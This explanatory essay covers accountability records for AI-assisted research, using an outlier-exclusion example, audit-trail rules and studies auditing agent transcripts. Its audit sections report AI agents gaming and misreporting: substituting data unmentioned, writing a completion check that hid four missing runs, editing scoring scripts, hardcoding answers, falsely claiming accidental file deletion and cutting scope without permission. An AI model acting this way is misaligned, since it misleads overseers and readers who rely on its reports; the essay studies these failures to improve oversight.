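A digital signature can show that M. Varga approved the removal of the 14 samples, but not what Varga meant by it. Varga might have meant "I looked at these samples and they are errors", "go ahead" or "ask me if this turns out to be wrong". An entry with a single field for the responsible person doesn't record which of these was meant.

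### Four roles that one name can hide

One or more people request an AI system's output, check it, decide to use it and answer for the result. In the outlier case, M. Varga did all four.

| Role | What M. Varga did | What a critic could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for the output | Requested a check for problems, and gave the assistant the treatment groups and the first p-value | Why did the assistant need to know which samples had received the treatment? |
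| Checked it | Reran the test the next day, without consulting the instrument log | Are the 14 values errors? |
| Decided to use it | Accepted the proposal after one minute | Why accept it before checking? |
| Answers for the result | Entered their own name | Will Varga correct the paper if the values turn out to be real? |

Larger teams divide these roles. Suppose a doctoral student asks the assistant, a statistician reruns the test and the head of the laboratory decides to drop the samples. If the entry names only the head, a critic may assume that the head examined the samples. If it names only the student, the person with the least power to refuse the exclusion will seem to have chosen it. The statistician may have checked only the arithmetic, while the other two believe that the statistician approved the exclusion. Naming a person for each role takes a few more words, but it shows when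 nobody did a check, because somebody has to write "nobody" next to "compared the samples with the instrument log".

*Building a Safe and Transparent Workflow* (Frutuoso, 2025) proposes a different division for clinical research, with a named person responsible for each of literature, data extraction, statistics and references. This helps a critic find the right person, but the entry "statistics: M. Varga" doesn't show whether Varga requested, checked or approved the exclusion. A team could easily combine the two divisions.

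The fourth role, accountability, becomes demanding after publication, when the first three have mostly ended. According to *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, it can involve answering other scientists' questions, sharing data and code, correcting or retracting the paper, and responding to allegations of misconduct. Whoever does this years later will need the record more than anyone else.

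### Why an AI system cannot answer for a paper

Authorship rules assign the fourth role to humans. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, expanded its guidance on AI in January 2026 (ICMJE, 2026). ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* excludes chatbots from authorship because they can't be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. Humans are therefore responsible for any submitted material that involved AI, and journals may in some circumstances treat a failure to disclose AI use as misconduct. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, took the same position on authorship earlier. COPE (2023) adds that AI tools are not legal entities, so they can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright agreements, and that authors are liable even for the parts of a manuscript that an AI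 tool produced.

*Authorship responsibilities* gives a philosophical argument for this rule. If a three-year-old breaks a plate in a gift shop, the child caused the damage, but most people would hold the parent responsible because the parent had a duty to supervise. A person is morally responsible for something only if they caused it, are a moral agent and had a relevant duty. The assistant meets the first condition, since it helped to cause the exclusion. The paper argues that it fails the second because current systems don't understand moral duties as people do and have no internal motivation to follow them. The paper acknowledges that this is controversial and that some philosophers require less of a moral agent.

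The authorship rule doesn't depend on settling this philosophical question. *Credit Where Credit Is Due* (Caparelli Piochi, 2026), a poster at a machine learning conference, gives more practical reasons: an AI system can't sign a copyright transfer, testify in a misconduct investigation, face professional sanctions or respond to criticism after publication. The last reason is debatable, since a chatbot could write a very good reply to a critic, but nobody could hold it to that reply, and the company that runs it might have withdrawn the model by then. A model that could be withdrawn soon after publication would be a poor choice of responsible person, even if it understood ethics perfectly.

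The case is harder when an agent does nearly everything, so no human has contributed enough to qualify as an author. *Authorship responsibilities* recommends that people be substantially involved from the beginning. If they weren't, they could still audit the data, reproduce the experiments or propose another interpretation. The paper calls this less than ideal, but the work would still be useful. M. Varga's team did not audit the data.

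### Older rules on changing a record

For decades, some laboratories have had to record a name and a reason when they change data. Technology Networks' *Audit Trail Requirements for a Digitalized Regulated Laboratory* traces the earliest such requirement for automated data systems to a 1978 US regulation covering laboratory studies that support applications to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). FindLaw's *Conduct of a nonclinical laboratory study* reproduces the rule, which requires that a change not obscure the original entry and that the record show the reason for the change, the date and the individual responsible.

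The FDA has enforced the requirement to give reasons. Ofni Systems' *Warning Letter* quotes an FDA letter to a laboratory whose audit trails showed that people had removed observations of "normal" without explanation. Unless the reason is recorded, an inspector can't tell whether someone was correcting an error or covering something up.

A later US regulation, 21 CFR Part 11, *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), sets conditions for electronic records and signatures in work under FDA rules. It requires software to keep a secure, time-stamped audit trail of every action that creates, modifies or deletes a record. It doesn't require a reason for each change, although Lab Manager's *Audit Trail Requirements for AI-Assisted Laboratory Systems* lists the reason among the standard Part 11 fields. Another rule, such as the 1978 regulation, may still require a laboratory to give a reason.

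Clinical trials have their own standard, good clinical practice. The current guideline, E6(R3), comes from ICH, which brings together drug regulators and the pharmaceutical industry. The guideline's main parts took effect in the European Union on 23 July 2025, according to EMA's *ICH E6 Good clinical practice*. Under the guideline, an audit trail should show what was entered or changed, "by whom, when and, where applicable, why".

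| Rule | Who | What | When | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US laboratory studies (1978) | The responsible individual | The change, with the original still readable | Date | Required |
| 21 CFR Part 11 (1997) | Authorised users, each with a unique signature | Entries and actions, with earlier information still readable | Date and time | Not mentioned |
| ICH E6(R3) | The person or system that made the change | The first entry and all changes or deletions | Date and time | Where applicable |

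If M. Varga's study had been a clinical trial, the ICH guideline would have made the exclusion much harder. The sponsor, the organisation responsible for the trial, should define exclusion criteria in advance and document the reason for leaving out any participant or data point. Once the people running the trial know who received the treatment, they should depart from the planned analysis only in exceptional circumstances, and the trial report should include any departure. The guideline applies whether a person or an AI system suggested the exclusion, so M. Varga would have had to defend "a standard outlier rule" to an inspector in either case.

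### What carries over to AI suggestions

Part 11's rule on signatures may be the most useful one to borrow. A signed record must show the signer's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, "such as review, approval, responsibility, or authorship". The first three meanings are close to the roles of checking, deciding and answering for the result. If M. Varga had needed to choose between "review" and "approval" at 14:06, only "approval" would have been accurate. Each signature must also belong to one individual, so "the research team" could not sign.

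Laboratories can also apply the ICH rule on delegation to AI. The investigator, who leads a trial at one site, may delegate tasks but keeps ultimate responsibility, and should supervise in proportion to the importance of the data and the risks to participants. The investigator should also record who received which tasks. A laboratory could keep a similar record for its AI systems, listing which ones may clean data and which may only comment on it.

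But these rules mainly concern changes to records, and an AI suggestion may influence a study without changing any record they cover. M. Varga's script leaves out 14 of the 412 samples each time it runs, but the data file still contains all of them, so an audit trail of that file would not include the exclusion. An audit trail of the script would include the new line but, like Git, not the rejected exclusion rules.

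The "who" in an audit trail can also leave out an AI system's contribution. Under the ICH guideline, the record of a correction to the data should identify "the person or computerised system" that made it. This works for an agent that edits a file by itself, but when a person carries out an AI system's suggestion, the audit trail records only the person.

There is also no simple AI equivalent of a qualified human assistant. Under the ICH guideline, people who receive delegated tasks should have suitable qualifications, and software should be validated, meaning tested to show that it meets set requirements for accuracy and reliability. A laboratory can validate a program that calculates averages by giving it numbers with known averages. Validating an assistant that might propose almost anything is much harder, especially if the provider can change the model without notice. Recording the model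 version, as Lab Manager recommends, shows which system the laboratory used, but not whether it was good enough for the task.

Reasons have also become easier to produce. A technician who had to explain why "normal" was wrong had to think of a reason, and a bad one might have been noticeable. An AI assistant can write a fluent reason for any change in a second, even if it proposed the change for a different reason. The "why" field is therefore better evidence if the person who made the decision writes it, even clumsily.

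### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, also requires logs, but only for systems that it classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must be able to automatically record, throughout their lifetime, events that help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and these include the identity of the people who verified the results. For other high-risk systems, a log could satisfy Article 12 without naming anyone who checked an output.

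Article 19 requires providers, the organisations that develop the systems or sell them under their own name, to keep the logs they control for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's compliance guide, gives the same minimum under Article 26 for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Six months may be enough to investigate a faulty product, but it is short for research. A critic who wrote to M. Varga a year after publication could find that everyone had lawfully deleted the logs.

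These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. National Law Review reports that it moved the starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives a starting date of 2 August 2028.

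The Act also has a narrow exemption for research. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A model that a laboratory builds only to count cells in its own images would probably qualify, but a commercial assistant would not, even if a scientist used it only for science. A second exemption covers research on AI systems before they reach the market, but not tests of them in real-world conditions.

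M. Varga's assistant therefore probably falls outside the research exemption. But the Act probably wouldn't require a log of the outliers, because suggesting exclusions in a laboratory dataset isn't normally a high-risk use. This could be different for, say, a team that studied an AI grading system by letting it grade real pupils.

The European Commission's guidelines on generative AI in research, published in March 2024 and revised in 2025, are more relevant to the outliers, although they are not legally binding. Under the guidelines, researchers are accountable for content produced with AI, and AI systems cannot be authors. The Commission also asks researchers to describe any substantial use of AI, which can include interpreting data and developing hypotheses but not basic help with writing. The outlier suggestion would very likely count as substantial use.

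### When the named person could not have prevented the error

All these rules hold a person responsible for errors that the person may have had little chance of preventing. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, a person with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and its makers. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly the aircraft in conditions for which years of automated flight had given them little practice. Much of the blame fell on them.

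Research records could create the same problem, because they attach a name and a time to every acceptance. Suppose a laboratory's agents produce 120 entries a day and one person has to sign them all. At three minutes each, this takes six hours. A reviewer with only two hours can spend one minute on each entry, as long as M. Varga spent on the outliers.

Even three minutes is too little for the entries that matter most. *Be transparent* recommends running AI-written code on test data with known outcomes, reviewing its logic line by line and testing unusual cases, which could easily take an hour. Looking up the 14 samples in the instrument log would take 28 minutes, at two minutes each. Signing is quick, though. Under Part 11, someone who signs 120 records in one continuous session has to enter both an identification code and a password for the first, but the password alone can be enough for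 the other 119.

More time wouldn't always help. A biologist may not know whether 2.5 standard deviations is a sensible limit for this instrument. If the assistant didn't mention the three rejected rules, even an expert might not discover them by reading its proposal. And a doctoral student who notices the problem may be unable to stop the head of the laboratory from submitting the paper.

*Authorship responsibilities* would still hold the human responsible if an AI agent fabricated data or plagiarised text. It acknowledges that this may seem harsh, since principal investigators don't usually take full responsibility for their students' misconduct. But unlike a student, an AI agent can't be held responsible, so otherwise nobody would answer for what it did. The paper notes that US federal rules allow a finding of misconduct when someone acted recklessly, even without intending to deceive,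 and argues that using AI in research without reviewing its output would be reckless. It calls for clearer guidance on distinguishing reckless use from merely negligent use.

The argument against leaving a gap is convincing, but limited. Somebody has to explain the exclusion and correct the paper, and M. Varga is the obvious person to do so, but that doesn't mean Varga deserves all the blame. Someone can owe readers an explanation for an error they had no realistic chance of catching, much as a new head of department may have to answer for a predecessor's accounts. The reviewer with one minute per entry is in a similar position, provided that they record what they really did. Writing "not checked, no time", for example, leaves the problem to whoever set the workload. But if they sign "reviewed" for entries they never opened, they have made a false statement, and a heavy workload only partly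 excuses it.

### Making the job possible

One reply to the crumple-zone objection is that nobody needs to check everything equally. The ICH guideline allows trial monitors to check samples of the data against the original records, and to adjust the sample size based on earlier results. It also calls for audit trail reviews to depend on risk.

Suppose 6 of the 120 daily entries contain a serious error. In two hours, the reviewer can spend three minutes each on 40 entries. If they choose these at random, they will see 2 of the 6 errors on average. Now suppose the team marks 12 entries as able to change a result, and these contain 4 of the 6 errors. The reviewer can spend eight minutes on each of the 12 and use the remaining 24 minutes for 8 random entries from the other 108. They will see all 4 errors in the marked entries and have about a 14% chance of seeing at least one of the other 2.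 They may still fail to recognise an error, but they have more time to check each marked entry.

This depends on marking the right entries. If the assistant does the marking, it might label the exclusion of the 14 samples "routine data cleaning", as a busy researcher might. The eight random entries guard against this. If 5% of the entries marked as routine contained serious errors, a reviewer who checked eight a day at random would have about an 87% chance of seeing at least one of them in a five-day week. The reviewer could then change how the team sorts its entries.

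Another reply is to bring in a second person. Frutuoso proposes that two people check critical claims and quantitative results, and that experts sign off on the selection of literature, data extraction, statistics and references. The nuclear software project and Zhou and Yu's rules for their own research also separate producers from checkers. If two checkers each independently miss 30% of errors, both will miss only 9%. But they won't be independent if both rely on the assistant's account of what it did. If that account leaves out the three rejected rules, the second checker will probably miss them for the same reason as the first. The second checker should therefore start from the data or the full transcript. They also need the authority to stop the exclusion, or their disagreement will only be recorded.

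Neither reply works for an agent that tries 10,000 configurations overnight. Reviewing them at three minutes each would take 500 hours, or more than twelve working weeks. It makes more sense for someone to answer for the set-up of such a run: the task, the data and tools the agent could use, when it had to stop, and the tests its output had to pass. Caparelli Piochi proposes something similar for cases where nobody can explain a model's reasoning. Authors would be accountable for the procedure they designed to validate its output, for disclosing the limits of that procedure, and for deciding to publish despite the remaining uncertainty. Named individuals would answer for specific parts of the work.

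This seems the fairest arrangement for long runs, because it makes people responsible for things they could control. It also better explains what went wrong with the outliers. M. Varga made the decisive choice, to give the assistant the treatment groups and the first p-value, before 14:02 and under no pressure to accept anything. Withholding both would have protected the study better than reviewing the proposal for longer.

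A researcher who is responsible for the set-up could still write a weak validation procedure, follow it exactly and blame the agent for any errors that got through. Someone else therefore has to be able to criticise the procedure, preferably before the run.

The person who signs may not have chosen the set-up either. A head of laboratory may have bought the system, decided that it should produce 120 entries a day and given a doctoral student two hours to review them. Under the ICH guideline, an investigator should have enough time and qualified staff to run a trial properly. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Most research teams are under no such obligation, but they could record who set the workload and how much time the reviewer had. The head of laboratory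 would then be the responsible person for the two-hour limit, and the student would be responsible only for how they used that time.

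## What audits of full records have found

An auditor with a full record of a project can try to reconstruct who made each choice and find errors that the published paper doesn't reveal. Both tasks are slow because a few days of work with AI agents can produce millions of words, so AI models did much of the reading in most of the audits described here.

### Who decided in three synchrotron sessions

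Luthra and colleagues audited their transcripts of three synchrotron sessions at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which totalled more than 50 hours of active work. One scientist worked with agents running on Anthropic's Claude to map thin films of nanoparticles. After each measurement, software chose the position for the next one. A lead agent turned the scientist's goals into tasks for four specialist agents, which operated the instrument, analysed the data, steered the measurements, and produced plots and reports.

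The transcripts contain 4,794 messages. The audit, which a newer Claude model carried out, had four main steps:

1. Label each message. Two raters (the same model with differently worded instructions) decided whether a message was mainly an idea, a decision, a finding, a correction, a question, a status report or something else. They couldn't see who had sent it.
2. Extract events. A long message may contain several ideas, so two separate passes listed every idea, decision, finding and correction. If only one pass found an event, two of three verifiers had to confirm it. A repeated idea counted once, where it first appeared.
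3. Link the events. The software linked each decision to the ideas or evidence behind it. It linked each correction to the wrong claim, to the message where someone first caught the problem and to the message reporting the fix.
4. Verify the links. A link counted only if two of three verifiers agreed that it was real.

The software also linked decisions to the file edits that carried them out. In one example, the scientist noticed that measurement 460 seemed to have an extra peak, and the lead agent asked the analysis agent to plot it over the neighbouring measurements. The analysis agent's first script missed the peak, but the agent could see it in the plot and wrote another script that located it. The team later used this peak to steer the measurements. An outsider can tell from the linked events that the idea came from the scientist and that an agent measured the peak.

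The scientist's share of the work depends heavily on what is counted. The ranges in this table cover the three sessions.

| What the audit counted | Scientist's share |
|---|---|
| Tokens (short pieces of text) | Under 1% |
| Messages | 16–19% |
| Messages that were mainly an idea | 58–72% |
| Ideas | 20–21% |
| Decisions | 31–38% |
| Ideas settled by someone other than their proposer | 51–55% |

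The two figures for ideas differ so much because the lead agent put many ideas into long messages about other things. In the last session, it proposed 283 ideas but wrote only 42 messages that were mainly an idea. The same record could therefore support a claim that a human led the work (72%) or the opposite claim (1%). Muellerklein's figure of 74% for contributions that people directed and AI carried out depends on a similar choice of unit.

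The shares of decisions are the most relevant measure of who decided, but between 52% and 62% of the scientist's decisions drew on another participant's idea, finding or correction, most often an idea from the lead agent. In another 30–37%, the scientist raised and settled the matter in a single message, usually an instruction.

Drawing on an agent's idea isn't a fault, since the head of a laboratory also relies on ideas from the staff. But the links don't show how carefully the scientist considered each idea, so an audit like this would treat M. Varga's one-minute acceptance the same as one that followed an afternoon with the instrument log.

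A version history would have preserved far less than the full record. The audit linked 226 of the scientist's 557 decisions to a particular file edit. It found no edit for the other 331, so someone with only the code would probably never learn of them.

### From a wrong setting to its correction

An audit can recover how a single mistake was found and fixed, as with the error in the minimum step between measurements in the last session. The lead agent had confirmed a step of 0.01 mm, but the scientist saw that the measurements still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. The setting was correct, but the program that chose the positions didn't apply it properly, and the steering agent corrected the program.

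An auditor who had only the settings would have agreed with the lead agent. The measured positions contradict the agent's claim, but an auditor would see this only if they thought to calculate the distances between those positions. Even with the transcript, the audit traces an error only to the message that made the wrong claim. In a case like this, it could attribute the error to the agent that confirmed the setting, although another agent may have written the faulty code.

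The audit found 392 corrections across the three sessions. In 59–68% of them, at least two participants were involved in introducing, catching or fixing the error. The scientist caught 9–20% of all errors, often by looking at plots. For instance, the scientist noticed that the measurements had drifted towards the wrong structure, and that the software had fitted orientations to data with no valid peaks. The agents caught 19 of the scientist's 21 errors, including a value off by a factor of ten and a wrong data folder.

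These counts can also point to a problem in the set-up. In the middle session, the specialist agents corrected many of the lead agent's statements about their own programs. Luthra and colleagues suggest this happened because the lead agent could keep only a fifth as much text in view as in the other sessions, and the software had to condense its history 21 times instead of once or twice. A team that learned this could fix the set-up, which would be more useful than telling the scientist to be more careful.

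The 392 do not include errors that nobody noticed, so a low number of corrections could mean that a team made few mistakes or that it missed most of them.

### How reliable the labels are

Luthra and colleagues checked the labels with two human annotators, whose initials match those of two of the study's authors. On 60 sampled messages, the annotators chose the same label 57% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

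κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement was about 19%, so κ = (0.57 − 0.19) / (1 − 0.19) = 0.47. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The sample deliberately included 17 messages on which the software's own raters had disagreed, so 0.47 probably understates agreement on ordinary messages. The software's agreement with each annotator (kappas of 0.44 and 0.48) was about as high as the annotators' agreement with each other.

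The annotators agreed even less on whether a message involved interpretation or only passed something on, with kappas from 0.22 to 0.38. The study's estimate that 61–67% of messages involved interpretation or judgment is therefore rough. In a sample of ideas, decisions, findings and corrections, the software classified 90% as involving interpretation or judgment, while the annotators classified 65% and 49% that way.

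The findings about who decided depend more on the chains of linked events. Two OpenAI models checked every correction chain and a random sample of 450 decision chains, and confirmed 79–87% of them. If only the chains that both models confirmed are counted, the estimated share of all participants' decisions that drew on someone else's input falls from 42–52% to 37–46%, but the general pattern holds.

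A human annotator checked only 13 of the 450 decision chains, chosen at random, and confirmed 8. Each of the two OpenAI models confirmed 12 of the same 13, but matched the human's verdict on only 7, which is no better than chance. With so few chains, this could easily be bad luck. But the two models' agreement with each other on 411 of the 450 chains looks less reassuring if a person would have rejected many of the chains they both accepted.

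Luthra and colleagues present these comparisons as a test of whether the findings depend on who applies the definitions, because nobody has a correct set of labels to check against. They note that the audit covers one scientist, one instrument and one agent platform. It can only count influence that appeared in a message.

### The dialog report

Few readers of a paper want to read 4,794 labelled messages. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* describes a shorter alternative, the human–AI dialog report. An AI agent follows a set of instructions to write it from the record of a finished collaboration. The researcher first chooses the audience, the level of privacy and the tone, which can be direct or diplomatic about the AI's mistakes. The agent then numbers the turns that have content and quotes the human's words exactly, in the original language, so that readers can check them against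 the record.

The central count is a "correction ledger" of every turn that changed the next technical step, the scope of the work or the conditions for accepting a result. It covers turns from human to AI and from AI to human, and a count of zero is legitimate. Changes of language or format are counted separately. The report also lists turning points, which are turns that changed the next answer. Each entry has the decisive quotation, the human and AI contributions in two columns, and what the AI could have done better. Because the counts depend on which turns qualify, the report includes the counting rule and gives the counts with and without borderline turns.

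The ledger for the 14 outliers would probably contain one change from the assistant to M. Varga and none in the other direction, with the quotation "a standard outlier rule". The entry under "what the AI could have done better" might be that the assistant should have chosen an exclusion rule before calculating its effect on the p-value. A reader would learn more from these few lines than from most disclosures.

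The synchrotron figures range from under 1% to 72%, which supports the decision to give no overall "AI share". Counting the errors that each side caught in the other's work is more informative. The scientist caught 53 errors that the agents had introduced, and the agents caught 19 of the scientist's, although these include minor slips that a correction ledger would leave out.

Nobody has yet shown how well the dialog report works. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* demonstrates its checking tools on two short mathematical claims, but its authors did not produce a dialog report for that example. Two people could test the method by identifying the turning points in the same transcript. If they agreed no better than the synchrotron annotators did on message labels, the report would depend substantially on who compiled it.

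### Errors that the paper alone does not reveal

Other audits start from a finished paper and check whether its results are sound. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied two "AI scientist" systems, which carry out research from hypothesis to finished paper. They gave the systems invented puzzles about sequences of shapes and colours, so that the underlying models couldn't have seen the answers in training.

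In one experiment, researchers secretly made 20% or 30% of the test answers wrong, so an honest method should have scored no more than about 80% or 70%. One of the systems, The AI Scientist v2, exceeded the limit in 5 of 20 runs and reported 100% in three of them. It had often replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had generated, and its papers sometimes failed to mention this. A reader might be suspicious of a score of 100%, but would need the code or logs to find the reason.

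Luo and colleagues then measured how much the logs and code help detect flaws. For each of four flaws, they assembled 200 projects, half with the flaw and half without, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. A Gemini model judged each project from the paper alone and again with the logs and code.

| Flaw | Correct from the paper alone | Correct with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an unsuitable benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
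| Letting test data into training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misusing a measure of performance | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Reporting only the best results | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

When given only the paper, the model did hardly better than chance. It detected 32% of the cases where researchers had reported only their best results, compared with 67% when given the full record. The outlier case, with its three unreported exclusion rules, resembles this flaw.

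This is good evidence that auditors should have more than the paper, but the size of the gain may not carry over to real submissions. Some flaws were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so Luo and colleagues inserted them by hand. When they added test data to the training set, for example, they changed the logs to match, which guaranteed that the logs contained evidence of the flaw. They also gave auditors the logs and code together, so the overall comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

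False alarms are a bigger practical problem. Even with the full record, the model flagged 30% of the projects that didn't have the flaw. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 papers a journal receives have a particular flaw. At the rates in this study, the model would flag 78 of those and 270 of the others, so only 22% of the flagged papers would have the flaw. The journal couldn't fairly reject papers on this basis, but it could use the flags to decide which logs a person should read. Newer models may well raise fewer false alarms than this one, which dates from 2025.

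### Papers that contradict their own logs

The agents tested in *Into the Unknown* had to supply their code and logs with every paper. Scientists, most connected with US national laboratories, each proposed a follow-up to their own published or forthcoming work and set the conditions it had to meet. The agents received these conditions in advance, including the rule that every number in the paper had to be traceable to an entry in the logs. They had no time limit and could return to their work up to five times.

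An AI judge compared each paper with its code and logs, and 114 of the 135 submissions failed the integrity check. The paper didn't match the code in 90 submissions, and reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence in 85. Submissions had to meet every integrity criterion to pass, but requiring only 90% of the criteria would have raised the number of passes only from 21 to 31. Under either rule, all the passes came from the same three of the nine agents.

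The agents also kept poor records. In 128 submissions, required files or records were missing or inadequate, including plans written before the tests, logs of individual training runs and lists of what the agent had attempted. Telling an agent to document its work is evidently not enough, which is another reason to have separate software record it.

People also read the transcripts of 64 submissions. In 58, they found that the agent had checked its own work too leniently. In 34, the agent recognised that it hadn't met a requirement, but settled for a weaker solution or reported the shortfall as a limitation instead of fixing it. In 21, it reduced the scope of the work without permission.

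One agent, Claude Fable 5, planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two sizes. The program that launched its experiments included only one of the sizes, so four planned runs never started. The agent then wrote a completion check that took its list of runs from the launch program instead of the plan, so the check reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete. The agent kept relying on this check in later reviews.

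Even if all 41 of those runs were logged perfectly, an auditor would find the four missing runs only by comparing the log with the original plan.

### Agents that score their own work

Agents can also inflate a result by controlling how it is measured. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked agents to improve the best published models on scientific prediction tasks. In a pilot study, an agent worked with the original code and data and reported its own score, which was seriously misleading on 5 of 12 tasks. The agent tested its model on only a favourable part of the data, used the test data to make design choices, changed the scoring script or wrote the answers directly into the output. Sometimes it hid a failure by claiming that legitimate model files had been deleted by accident.

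Zhong and colleagues point out that such behaviour doesn't require intent to cheat. The published code often lacked a clear definition of the score or a fixed split between training and test data, so an agent trying hard to raise the score had many ways to do so.

The main study divided the work among three agents. One tried to improve the model without access to the test data. Another ran the finished model on the test data and calculated the score. A third, the auditor, then read the transcript and looked for misconduct. On each of 20 sets of scientific tasks, at least one of the four systems tested improved on the best published result, and the auditors flagged no runs.

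The lack of flags doesn't show that auditing deterred the agents. Zhong and colleagues had also repaired the data splits, standardised the scoring and removed the agents' access to the test data, and any of these changes could have prevented the problems seen in the pilot. Restricting access probably accounted for much of the improvement.

They did test the auditors separately. Auditing agents built on models from three companies read the pilot transcripts, and all caught every known case. People who checked a sample of the clean runs agreed with the auditors' verdicts. This is encouraging, but the known cases were severe and came from only five tasks. If there was one case per task, an auditor that misses 45% of cases would still catch all five about one time in twenty.

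### When the auditor is an AI model

Audits of this size are hardly possible without AI. The synchrotron transcripts contain about 6.6 million tokens, or roughly 5 million words. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 330 hours to read them once, more than six times the length of the sessions. The judge in *Into the Unknown* took 63 hours to evaluate submissions that took the agents 1,943 hours to produce.

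The main risk is that an AI auditor shares the blind spots of the system it audits. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* warns that this may happen if both had the same training. In the synchrotron study, a Claude model decided which ideas should be credited to other Claude models. The judge in *Into the Unknown*, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the nine contestants and received 11 of the 21 passes. It may have been the best contestant, since it was among the newest. Scientists tested the judge by reviewing a sample of papers, but these all came from three other models, so the test couldn't show whether the judge was lenient towards its own work.

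That test did give the judge some support. The scientists made 41 comments on whether the papers had met the goal of the follow-up, and the judge agreed with all of them. It agreed with 83% of their criticisms about major weaknesses and 64% of those about scientific quality, counting only criticisms that its criteria covered. In one case, a scientist objected that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work had motivated the new method. The judge had rated the same discussion as substantive because it included comparisons with earlier work. The scientists weren't asked to compare the papers with the logs, though, so these figures provide little evidence about the 114 integrity failures.

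Repeating an audit tests its consistency, which is easier to establish than its correctness. GPT-6 Astra judged 52 submissions four times each and gave the same integrity verdict every time for 86.5% of them. Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 69.2%, even though its answers on individual criteria were more consistent. A submission has to meet every criterion, so one changed answer can reverse the verdict. A researcher accused of misconduct based on a single run could reasonably ask for another.

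Using a model from a different company should help, and Luthra and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues both did this. But models from different companies may still make similar mistakes. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* cites a 1986 experiment in which independently developed programs tended to fail in the same cases. The paper recommends that a person or a different model repeat the audit on a sample.

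It also recommends withholding the agent's own reasoning from the auditor. The auditor can still receive the commands, files and results without the agent's explanation of why they are fine, so this is compatible with the finding by Luo and colleagues that logs make errors much easier to detect. In the outlier case, such an auditor would see all four exclusion rules and the single reported result.

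The most direct way to find out whether an AI auditor is good enough is to test it on planted errors. M. Varga's laboratory could take 40 old transcripts, add a convenient exclusion to 20 of them, and count how many the auditor flags in each group. The test would take a few days and show roughly how many bad exclusions the auditor misses and how many false alarms it raises.

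## What AI companies record about AI work in their own research

AI companies use their own models to help build new ones, and they hold the transcripts, code changes and test results of that work. Outsiders usually see only a few totals the companies calculated from these records.

### Google DeepMind's figure of 88%

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses how far AI has automated the company's own research. It reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and finds that AI is automating some components of the research while people remain involved.

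A Russian news report, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), gives the main figures. AI writes more than 75% of DeepMind's production code. The share of pull requests (proposed code changes) that people handed over entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. About 88% of changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. This appears to be every change that people had not fully handed over, since the 88% and the 11.9% add up to about 100%.

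That class is very broad and could include both a change that an engineer designed and mostly wrote and one where the engineer corrected an agent once. "Needed" may also be too strong, because a log can show that a person stepped in but not whether the agent would have failed without help.

People also check every change before release, including those that agents made alone. The human share of the work at DeepMind therefore depends on the measure:

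| What is counted | Human share |
|---|---|
| Production code written | Under 25% |
| Changes that a person steered or contributed to | About 88% |
| Changes that a person checked before release | 100% |

The first two figures are compatible because a person can steer a change without writing much of it. Suppose DeepMind made 100 changes of 100 lines each, and agents wrote every line of the 12 that people had fully delegated. If AI wrote 7,500 of the 10,000 lines overall, it must have written 6,300 of the 8,800 lines (72%) in the 88 changes that count towards the human share.

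None of these figures shows whether AI is speeding up the research. To assess this, DeepMind relied partly on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists. It also uses an index of Gemini's abilities, based on 92 tests, which has risen by 0.118 points a month since 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. This is about 30% faster, but the difference isn't statistically significant, so it is compatible with both no acceleration and quite a large one. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributes to more investment and computing power. An index of test scores can't separate those causes from help by AI. A record of which experiments the models had proposed, and what came of them, would be better evidence.

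Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Gemini 4 Argon* notes that this assessment is new for the company. Mowshowitz is wary of such "holistic" assessments, in which a company runs various tests and then judges the results as a whole. In Mowshowitz's view, they work if the company has a strong safety culture, but fail completely if its managers only want to appear careful.

DeepMind's leaders have since sounded more confident about AI's role. In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads the company, told the Financial Times that self-improvement, in which AI models help develop their successors, was driving the recent leap in its models' abilities, as Mathur (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. According to unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026), the interview gave no figure for the size of the effect. Kavukcuoglu's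 statement doesn't necessarily contradict the October report, because Google has released more models since then, including Gemini 4 Neon in November. But without newer figures, outsiders can't tell whether the research process changed in those weeks or only the way the company describes it.

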